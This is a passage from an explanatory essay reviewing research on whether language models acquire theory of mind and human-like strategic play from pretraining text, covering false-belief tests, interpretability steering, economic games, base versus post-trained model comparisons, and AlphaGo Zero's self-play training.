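The same study found one effect that text can explain. People chose the original place more often when the story ended with "thinks", whether or not David had seen the move, and so did most models. The human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. A speaker who knew that the wine was in the garage would normally say that David "knows" it is there, so "thinks" hints that he is wrong. A network can apparently learn this hint from how people use the word.

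### Watching the ability appear during pretraining

A few developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. Unlike finished models, checkpoints can show when a skill arose. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) used checkpoints of OLMo 2 and confirmed that the test stories were not in its training data, which is public. The model learned grammar very early but did better than chance on false-belief tests only after processing about an eighth of its training text.

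The table shows how often the base models favoured the original place (the garage) at the end of pretraining, calculated from the published accuracies. A model that perfectly tracked what David knew would favour the garage 100% of the time when he was away and 0% when he watched.

| OLMo 2 size | "goes to get", away | "goes to get", watched | "thinks", away | "thinks", watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
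| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

When the story ended with "thinks", the 13-billion model answered 94% of the false-belief stories correctly, but it gave the same answer in 81% of the stories where David had watched the move, so most of that success came from the word. The endings with "goes to get" are more informative because they contain no such hint. With those endings, what David had seen changed the 13-billion model's answers by 44 percentage points and the 32-billion model's by 58. Neither model had any post-training, so this is fairly direct evidence that pretraining on text can produce some sensitivity to what a character knows, at least in larger models.

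Model size alone is not enough to produce an understanding of minds. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, compared OLMo 2, trained on four or five trillion tokens, with the Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion. Even the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model performed at chance. People learn to understand minds from far less language, so they may also rely on something else.

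Rivière and colleagues also asked simpler questions about the stories. The 13-billion OLMo 2 model generally learned where an object was before it learned where someone believed it to be, as one would expect if the second skill builds on the first. Other answers were inconsistent. Marta moved the wine herself, yet when the story ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage. It could name who moved the wine but not who had first put it away. A reader following the story would find both questions trivial. The model seems to have acquired several partly separate habits, some of which respond to David's knowledge, rather than one consistent picture of who knows what.

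Post-training changed the results unevenly. Instruction tuning and training on preferred answers improved the 13-billion model on false-belief stories with "goes to get". Across the 17 models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, however, further training for step-by-step reasoning made performance on such stories worse. (The models had to complete the story at once, with no chance to reason first.)

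### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In probing, they record the activations for many stories and train a small classifier to predict some fact from them, such as whether David believes the wine is in the garage. If the classifier succeeds on new stories, the activations contain information that predicts the belief. But the classifier may be relying on a related fact, such as whether David left the house, and the network may not use the information at all.

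Causal intervention tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes as predicted. For example, they might copy activations from a story in which David watched into one in which he was away. If the model then answers "fridge", the copied activations influenced its answer.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues used a version of this method called steering on OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They took pairs of stories that differed only in the ending and computed the average difference in activations,

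v = average of (h_thinks − h_goes)

where h stands for the activations at the last token in a given layer. They then replaced h with h + v or h − v while the model read a story on a different theme. Adding v to a story that ended with "goes" made the model behave more as if the ending were "thinks". It got more false-belief stories right and more true-belief stories wrong. Subtracting v had the opposite effect.

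So the network contains a direction that corresponds to "thinks" and influences its answers. This direction helps the model succeed on false-belief stories, but it pushes the answer the same way whether or not David saw the move, so it doesn't represent what he believes. The experiment also used an instruction-tuned model, so unlike the checkpoint results, it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

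### Experiments that could settle the question

Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose pretraining a model on text without the standard false-belief stories. A model may learn the general pattern of such stories even if it never sees the exact test. If a model trained on the filtered text did as well on false-belief tests as one trained on the full text, its performance could not depend on that pattern.

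A more drastic filter would remove all talk of mental states, including words such as "think", "know" and "believe". The model would then resemble the first Nicaraguan signers, who had a language but few signs for the mind. The test stories would have to end with "goes to get" rather than a mental-state verb, because the model would not have learned those verbs. Comparing this model with a second one, trained on text with an equal amount of unrelated material removed, would show how much of any decline came from having less training text.

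If the filtered model still distinguished the case where David watched from the case where he was away, it would have learned to do so from descriptions of what people do. If it failed while the comparison model succeeded, that would support the view that people learn about minds largely from how others talk about them. But along with the vocabulary, the filter might have removed many examples of people being mistaken, because passages that discuss beliefs are often ones where somebody turns out to be wrong.

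## Whether language models play economic and repeated games as people do

A false-belief story has one right answer, but the best choice in a bargain or a contest depends on what the other people choose, and they are also guessing what the others will do. Economists study such situations with simple games played for points or money. They have records of many thousands of people playing these games, so researchers can check whether language models make the same choices.

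A model can match the average human choice without matching the variety of choices across different people. It can also play better than most people, in which case it will match neither the average nor the variety. If pretraining passes on human conduct, a model's average choice should be close to the human average, and perhaps its choices should be as varied too. The source of a model's skill at a game is harder to identify, because the training text also contains textbooks that explain the best strategy.

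### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. The table shows the points that Akata, Schulz and colleagues used in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025).

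| Game | Choices (first player, second player) | Points (first player, second player) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate, cooperate | 8, 8 |
| | cooperate, defect | 0, 10 |
| | defect, cooperate | 10, 0 |
| | defect, defect | 5, 5 |
| Battle of the sexes | football, football | 10, 7 |
| | ballet, ballet | 7, 10 |
| | different choices | 0, 0 |

In the beauty contest, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects the others to reason that far picks 22, and one more step gives 15. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player ignores the others, and a level-k player makes the best response to players of level k−1. With endless steps, everyone picks 0, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies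 from which no player gains by changing alone. People stop much earlier, and in the original experiment their average guess was about 37.

In one common version of the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens every round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, but a player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything gets 44. The equilibrium is to contribute nothing. People typically start by contributing about half of their tokens and then give less and less over later rounds.

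### Early signs of likeness

The first studies found many similarities between how language models and people play. In 2023 the economist John Horton proposed treating a language model as *homo silicus*, a simulated subject that researchers can give money and preferences and then observe. Gati Aher and colleagues gave GPT models the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The models reproduced the general human pattern. In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries on several games. According to a review by Teo (2026), *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Mei's team found the models' average play statistically indistinguishable from that of a randomly chosen person, though somewhat more generous.

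Other early results differed more from human play. Teo cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. He proposes a general explanation for such differences. Human choices, on his account, consist of the textbook solution plus a correction, δ, that arises because people can calculate only so far. A language model has read the textbooks, so it gives the solution without the correction:

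human choice = textbook solution + δ

model's choice = textbook solution

The proposal does not fit his own example, because the textbook solution to a single prisoner's dilemma is to defect, and GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than people did. But it does complicate any argument about inheritance, since human text includes economists' analyses of these games as well as descriptions of how ordinary people treat each other. A model that imitates text might therefore play like an economist, a considerate friend or an undergraduate in a laboratory, depending on which passages the prompt resembles.

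Models' memory of well-known games is a further problem. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer and less famous game to reduce this problem. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is safe, but if the other player does that, asking for 19 brings in 39. If the other player is likely to realize this and ask for 19, asking for 18 is better. In the original experiment with 108 people, the typical choice was 17, three steps down from 20.

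Gao and colleagues ran the 11–20 game 1,000 times with each of eight models in early 2024. All the more advanced models mostly asked for 20 or 19, so they reasoned less deeply than people. Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the famous beauty contest game. The models correctly recited the rules of the beauty contest 75–100% of the time, but could almost never recite those of the 11–20 game. This suggests that some of their apparent depth in the beauty contest came from having read about it.

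The evidence is indirect, though. Two Claude models treated the bonus as going to the player who asked for one shekel more, so part of the failure came from misreading the rules rather than misjudging the other player. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also made the same choices when the researchers changed the payoffs in a way that leads people to ask for 19 more often. These models are now old, and their successors may also have been trained on text about the 11–20 game.

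### Retaliation and taking turns

Repeated games test whether a player responds to what the other player has done. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, received nothing, and then defected in the remaining nine.

The researchers call this unforgiving, but it earned GPT-4 90 points. Forgiving the program at once would have earned only 72, because the program never retaliated. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, it defected from the start. It began to cooperate again only when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, which also makes people more forgiving.

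GPT-4 played the battle of the sexes badly. People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between football and ballet. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time. The two therefore met in only half the rounds, and GPT-4 earned 50 points. Taking turns would have earned it 85, so even a completely selfish player would have done better to give way every other round.

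GPT-4 could predict the pattern but did not use its predictions when choosing its own moves. When asked to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards, and when it only watched two other players, it was right from the third. It started alternating from the fifth round once the prompt told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The same gap between stating a belief and using it appears in stories about what people know.

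Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without the instruction to predict first. In the battle of the sexes, people coordinated more often with the model that predicted first and earned about 0.7 points more per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, they and the model cooperated slightly more often when it predicted first, but their scores barely changed. Participants were also more likely to believe the model was a person when it had been told to predict first.

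The evidence on inheritance from these experiments is mixed. GPT-4 could recognise the human convention of taking turns, which it may well have learned from text, but recognising the convention did not lead it to take turns itself. Later models usually reason before they answer, which may have the same effect as the extra instruction given to GPT-4.

### Playing at a fixed depth

People also change how they play as a game goes on. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), Teo tested whether models do the same, using one older family of open models, Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo varied settings such as the prompt and the randomness of the output, for a total of 360 combinations.

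In the public goods game, the contributions of 96 people in St. Gallen fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round depending on model size. No combination of settings matched the human decline. The 32-billion-parameter model gave more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end, as people tend to. But when told that a round was the last, the model almost always contributed its usual amount, whereas people typically give less at the end.

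In another test, Teo told each model how much the others contributed on average and asked what it would give. For every extra token the others gave, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more. People who match others' contributions typically give 0.5 to 0.7 more, so the model responded to the group much as they do. Teo concludes that the models select a depth of reasoning that suits the type of game and keep it, without revising their beliefs between rounds.

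The make-up of the groups could explain part of this result. Each simulated group consisted of copies of one model with the same settings. Human groups usually include some people who contribute little, and the others cut their own contributions in response. When every copy gives ten tokens, there are no low contributions to prompt such cuts. Mixing a model with human players, or with recorded human play, would show whether it responds when others stop contributing.

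The missing last-round drop is harder to explain this way, because a player who is told the game is about to end has a reason to keep the tokens even if no one else is free riding. Whether the drop appears may depend on model size. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which larger models did defect in the last round of games with a known end.

### Human variety

Models also fall short in the beauty contest, where their guesses vary less than people's. Some people guess near 22 or 33 and others near 50 or above, because some think further ahead than others. Each model in Teo's study mostly gave one or two answers. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 44.44 almost every time, even with the randomness turned up. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the highest possible average instead of the likely average of 50.

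Adding randomness spreads a model's answers around its usual one, but it does not make the model reason like several different people. Pooling models with different settings came closer to the spread of people's answers. On Teo's measure of relative spread, a single configuration scored 0.109, the pooled group 0.179 and people 0.200.

Much stronger models also give less varied answers than people do. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on records of economic games and personality surveys. They divided the standard deviation of each model's answers by that of people's answers, so a model as varied as people would score 1. Averaged over nine tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.53, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.63 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The models came much closer to people's average answers than to the spread of those answers. Claude Opus 5's average was off by about a quarter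 of a human standard deviation, the smallest error among the leading models. Centaur, a model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 0.93 for variety but was less accurate about the average.

Huang and colleagues also compared the full range of choices that models and people made in single-round games. They measured how far, on average, the models' choices would have to move to match the human ones. Two samples of people differ by about 2. DeepSeek V3.2 differed from people by 16.9, the best result for a general-purpose model, and Claude Opus 5 differed by 26.7. Newer or more capable models did not always play more like a human population.

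Pretraining may still have captured human variety, because a prompt that only asks for a choice may bring out much the same character every time. Gao and colleagues tried describing a different person in each prompt, including details such as age, income and religion, but the models' choices did not become more varied. Only a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on the original participants' choices and reasons matched the human spread in the 11–20 game. This barely tests inheritance, because the model had already seen the answers it was meant to reproduce. Training after pretraining may also narrow a model's choices, and a comparison with the base model could reveal this.

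### Playing better than the average person

Leading models reason further than people in the beauty contest. Teo cites experiments by Alekseenko and colleagues in which models guessed around 18, while people guessed around 37. If people average 37, the winning number is between 24 and 25, which is closer to 18 than to 37, so the model would usually do better than an average person. But it would lose to someone who had judged the others correctly, because it overestimates how far ahead they think.

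The same experiments included a two-player version, in which the lower number always wins, so choosing 0 can never lose. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models failed to use this. Low guesses therefore don't prove that a model has worked out the game it is playing.

Huang and colleagues measured how often models won beauty contests against recorded human players. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, winning 17% of their sessions, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol won 10% and GPT-5.4 won 8%. Whether these rates are good depends on the number of players, since an average player in a group of ten would win 10% of the time. But they suggest that stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily help against people who reason less, possibly because the stronger models guess too low.

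Dagaev and colleagues used a game in which copying a textbook answer is much harder. Two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. An even split gives each state about 11 trips, but it loses five states to four against a plan of 2, 16, 1, 17, 23, 16, 2, 22 and 1. Any plan can lose to another, so players have to guess what kinds of plans their opponents will submit.

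In a tournament with 207 plans from people and 207 from language models, people took all top ten places. They won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models. About 27% of the models' plans were close to an even split, compared with 7% of people's, and the models relied heavily on a few numbers such as 11. People barely changed their plans between this tournament and one with only human players, so they did not win by outguessing the models in particular.

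But the pool included some very small models, which pulled the average down. Based on the published scores, the average human plan earned about 238 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268. These four models did clearly better than the average participant, but none of their plans reached the top ten, which required at least 340 points.

### Adapting to the length of the game

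A good player should also notice when the value of a reputation changes. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and collected almost 32,000 decisions with the models' written reasons. Most tournaments started with two copies each of two language models and ten standard programs, for a total of 24 players. Every player played every other, and after each of five phases, successful strategies gained copies and weak ones lost them.

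Each match had a fixed probability p of ending after every round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, always cooperating earns 3/p points on average, and always defecting earns 5 + (1 − p)/p. Always cooperating therefore earns more when p is below one half. The table gives these averages, which ignore the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds, and how often two models cooperated.

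| Chance of ending after each round | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When future rounds were unlikely, Gemini switched to defection and grew from two copies to 16 in that tournament. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and died out. It mentioned opponents in its written reasons about as often as Gemini did, in roughly three-quarters of the sample. In one case it cited the 75% chance that the match would end, then argued that cooperating might build trust.

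Payne and Alloui-Cros take the models' different styles as evidence that they reason rather than recall. But many textbooks advise cooperating in long games and defecting in short ones, so Gemini could have learned the rule from text and applied it. The two styles do show that training on a large amount of human text doesn't lead to one particular way of playing. However, the tournaments involved no people and ran each condition only once, so they cannot show that the models play better than humans. In the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, a hand-written program that estimated its opponent's strategy did better than either model.

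### Spotting patterns in rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people more directly. It used records of 411 people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, and gave four models the same task. A player who chooses at random breaks even in the long run, so winning consistently requires finding the bot's habits. Some bots followed a fixed rule in 90% of rounds, such as playing the move that beats their own previous one, while others looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to exploit them.

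Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the bots with fixed rules, mainly because they worked out the rules sooner. By the end of a game, people won about as often as these models. GPT-OSS 120B, a smaller open model, did worse than people and got worse as the game went on. Older models were much weaker than the best of these. In an earlier study that used a ten-round version, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 still did worse than people.

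To describe the difference, Wang and colleagues had an AI system search for short computer programs that predicted each player's next move. The simplest program that fitted people well counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models counted how often one move followed another, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept an even larger table. If a bot plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation, it plays each move a third of the time, so a simple count doesn't help predict its next move, but a record of which move follows which predicts it perfectly.

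The researchers treat these programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, not as descriptions of what happens inside a brain or a network. The human program describes an average, and some people probably track more than it does. People also had to remember earlier rounds, while the models could see them.

None of the fitted programs included the possibility that the opponent was also studying the player, so in level-k terms both people and models played at level 1. Both generally won less often against the bots that adapted to them. In the inspection game, however, the decision-making model that best fitted GPT-5 did account for the opponent's reactions, so the limit may be specific to the game against the bots or to the models that played it.

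Imitating the average player would not have produced the faster detection that Wang and colleagues found. But a bot that follows a rule has no beliefs or intentions to understand, and a player can beat it by keeping good statistics on its moves. The result is therefore better evidence that models can learn an opponent's habits than that they have inherited human insight into other people. Some of the skill may also have come from post-training, as in the theory-of-mind tests.

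## Which stage of training makes play human-like

Almost all the models in these game studies had been through post-training, so their human-like play could come from the human text, the post-training, or both. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions can separate the two, but only for models whose developers have published the weights.

### Predicting people's moves in long games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 such pairs from 23 model families. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, rather than playing the games themselves.

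In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that may lose value with each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale describes a new product in each of 20 rounds, and the buyer must judge how far to trust the descriptions. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to deal with another trader. The remaining decisions came from the 195 people who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes in a study by Akata and colleagues.

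The researchers gave each model the rules and the record of a game up to the point where the person had to choose. They then read the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers. In bargaining, for example, the predicted chance of acceptance was

p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(reject)]

This method suits base models, which are often bad at following instructions but always produce probabilities for the next token. The researchers calculated the correlation between each model's predictions and what people did, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

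Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. The table gives the number of wins for base models, followed by the number for post-trained models. (The totals differ between columns because the researchers filtered out unusable pairs separately each time.)

| Game | All rounds | First round only | Later rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
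| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | 81–13 | too few cases | not reported |

Each model received the prompt in its usual format, plain text for base models and a chat layout for the others, but this difference does not explain the result. Base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat layout, which the base models had never been trained on. Changing the instructions also made little difference. Across ten versions, including one that told the model to maximise personal gain, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

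The margin overstates the evidence because many of the pairs are closely related to each other. The filters removed about half of the 480 possible comparisons, either because a model gave too little probability to the permitted answers or because neither model predicted people even moderately well. Without the filters, base models still won 380 comparisons to 100.

The best correlations between the models' predictions and people's choices were about 0.5, which accounts for a quarter of the variation, so a model could win a comparison without predicting well. Even a perfect forecaster would fall short of 1, because people in the same situation do not all choose alike. The post-trained models' correlations were sometimes negative. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 and the post-trained version had one of −0.36, meaning that the post-trained version tended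 to predict acceptance where people refused. The people in all these games were playing against language models, usually without knowing it, and they might treat human opponents differently.

### One-off choices and textbook answers

Post-trained models did better than base models when there was no history to consider. Shapira and colleagues tested this on about 93,000 human decisions from 2,416 games in which two players each choose once between two options. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons and were ahead in all 12 types of game. They also won 62 of 90 comparisons on choices between two lotteries, where there is no opponent. In the first round of the long games, they again won more comparisons than base models, but only the bargaining result was statistically significant.

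The proposed explanation is a normative bias: post-training teaches a model how people ought to act rather than how they do act, because raters reward answers that seem fair and sensible. In a one-off game, people's choices are fairly close to the theoretical solution, so a model that leans towards that solution predicts them well. After several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and return favours, and the same leaning makes the model's predictions worse.

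A standard formula for training on preferences makes the mechanism more concrete. If π₀(x) is the probability that the base model gives to an answer x, r(x) is the reward for that answer, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the base model, the ideal result of training is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose a base model correctly gives a 40% chance that an insulted player will refuse a profitable offer out of spite. If accepting earns one more unit of reward than refusing and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4. The model's probability of refusal then falls from 40% to 8%.

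But the explanation combines two senses of "ought", what raters approve of and what game theory prescribes. These can conflict in a single prisoner's dilemma, where raters may approve of cooperation but the textbook solution is to defect. The evidence from one-off games supports only the game-theoretic sense, since post-trained models' predictions correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models.

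The results for one-off games are also less certain than those for long games. In an appendix, no model's correlation with human choices in one-off games is above 0.16, so it is hard to conclude that either base or post-trained models are clearly more human-like there. The lottery result varies between model families. Post-training raised the correlation of Llama 3 70B from 0.41 to 0.75, but the base versions of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 with at least 4 billion parameters matched or outperformed their post-trained versions.

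### Psych-201

A much larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), also found a drop in human-likeness, but a smaller one. Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled records of hundreds of psychology experiments into a dataset called Psych-201, which contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. The tasks range from economic games and gambles to memory tests and moral dilemmas. They scored models on how much probability they gave to each person's actual response, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

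Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average difference, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. A d of 0.11 means the average loss rose by 11% of its standard deviation, which is a small effect. The difference appeared in all three model families tested and in every type of experiment, and was largest in tests of language and reasoning.

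The gap is growing. In the Qwen family, d for instruction-tuned models rose from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. Meanwhile the base models became better at predicting people from one generation to the next. Better pretraining thus seems to capture more of how people behave, as one would expect if models inherit human conduct from text. (Some of the improvement may have other sources, since developers now add text generated by other models to the pretraining data.)

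Binz and colleagues found that post-training also made models worse at predicting people's choices in economic games and risky decisions, whereas Shapira's team found that post-trained models predicted one-off games and lotteries better. The two teams measured success differently. Suppose that 60%, 70% and 80% of people choose the first option in three problems, and a model predicts 90%, 95% and 99%. Its predictions correlate almost perfectly with the human figures because it puts the problems in the right order. But it is far too confident, so its average log loss is 0.95, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%.

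Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation. If post-training only made models more certain, their most probable answer would match people's choices as often as before, but Binz's team found that it matched less often. The team also gave the models each participant's age, nationality, education and other details, which hardly changed the predictions of base or post-trained models. Such descriptions also failed to make models' choices more varied in Gao's experiment.

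### Fine-tuning on human choices

Further training does not have to make a model less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Training again consisted of predicting the next token, but only tokens that recorded a person's choice counted toward the loss. Centaur's further training was therefore still imitation, but of recorded behaviour instead of general text.

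Centaur's average loss was 0.44 for people whose data it had not seen, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. In one study of economic games, participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial player with similar statistics. On the same task, Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the artificial player. On Psych-201 experiments unlike those it had trained on, its advantage had an effect size (d) of 0.28, more than twice the average drop from instruction tuning.

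It is less clear how far such gains extend to new situations. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same choices. All 14 beat the best base model without this training on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on 18 new ones. That base model had 14 billion parameters, more than most of the trained models, so the result doesn't mean that the training harmed them. But it does suggest that people's choices in one set of experiments only partly predict their choices in another.

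Some critics suspected that Centaur merely continues the pattern of a person's earlier choices without using information about the task. Oh and Gobet tested this in their own models by hiding what participants had seen and the feedback they had received. The models lost about three-quarters of their gains from training, so they must have been using that information.

### From predicting moves to making them

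A model that predicts a person's next move well may still behave quite differently from that person when it makes every move itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until they swap halfway through. People seldom switch options, so a rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right about most of their moves, but a player who follows this rule never switches, even after the payoffs swap.

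When Centaur received its own earlier choices instead of a person's, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stuck with the wrong option to the end. Ordinary Llama predicted moves less accurately, but its switching was closer to how a learner should switch. The comparison data came from a simulated learner, not from people. Centaur's developers reported that it explored about as much as people in a different task, but Namazova and colleagues found that in this task it lacked the human tendency to explore more when more choices remain. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, because accurate prediction does not reveal how people decide.

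In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined how post-training changes the way models play. They tested seven families of open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages: after pretraining, after instruction tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven games where individual and group interests can conflict.

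In one of the games, each player can give up some of its own payoff to give the other two a larger benefit. Base models did so 53–54% of the time, whatever the size of the benefit. The rate fell to 13–16% after instruction tuning and 9–12% after the last stage. Across the six games with a simple cooperative option, showing the players 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after instruction tuning and 11 after the last stage. Most of the change therefore came from instruction tuning, in which models imitate example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards.

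These results fit the textbook version of the normative bias better than the idea that raters make models kinder. They don't show that the base models played more like people, since no people took part. A player who cooperates about half the time regardless of the payoffs may hardly be considering them, whereas people do respond to payoffs. In that respect, post-training may have made play more human-like while making the models worse at predicting people.

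The wording of a game can also hide the effects of training. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had three post-trained models of 32 to 72 billion parameters play the prisoner's dilemma. The models cooperated in every round when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not when the options had neutral names. Even with the original names, the Llama model almost always defected once it could reason step by step.

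### Strategic skill without an opponent

Reasoning before answering is also the most likely source of the strategic skill that recent models have gained. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people on all 144 basic types of game with two players and two options each. In games that require coordination, pairs of GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, succeeded 44–56% of the time, about as often as people (47–53%). The other models succeeded 17–33% of the time, but they differ from GPT-OSS in several ways besides reasoning, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the gap.

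Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning on checkable problems in mathematics and programming, with no opponent. Working through possibilities carries over easily to games. A model that has learned to check each case of a proof can also work out what to do if the employer inspects and if she doesn't. Predicting the employer's choice first helped GPT-4.1 in Sohail's inspection game, so some of the benefit of reasoning may come simply from considering what the other player will do.

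If this is right, pretraining may have supplied the knowledge of how people behave, and reinforcement learning the practice in using it. The improvement would then be evidence neither that text was enough nor that models need competition. To test this, researchers could train a base model further on only mathematics and code, then have the versions from before and after that training play the same games against people. They would need to score skill and likeness to people separately, because one may rise while the other falls. In Psych-201, reasoning models had lost more of their likeness to people than any other kind of model.

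## Human data against self-play in game-playing agents

Game-playing programs allow a cleaner comparison between human data and competition than language models do, because researchers can train the same kind of network with or without human games and then count wins. The result depends on the kind of game. In two-player zero-sum games, programs trained only by self-play have beaten both the best human players and programs that learned from human games. In games that require partners, self-play has produced agents that play very well with copies of themselves but badly with anyone else.

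### Go with and without human games

DeepMind first trained one network in its Go program AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it with reinforcement learning in games against itself. DeepMind trained another network to predict who would win those games. During play, a search procedure used both networks to look ahead along promising lines. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

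Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the method. For each position, a single network gives a probability p to every possible move and an estimate v of the result. The search uses these to explore continuations and returns a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides of a game by choosing moves according to π, and the game ends in a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

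(z − v)² − Σ π log p

(The full formula also has a term that keeps the weights small.) The network learns to predict the game's result and to suggest, without a search, the moves that it previously needed a search to find. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. The log p term has the same form as a language model's pretraining loss, but its target is the program's own improved choice instead of a person's.

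Starting from random moves, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, under the time limits used in the Lee Sedol match. During training, it rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and came to favor some previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, a long capturing sequence that is among the first things human beginners learn.

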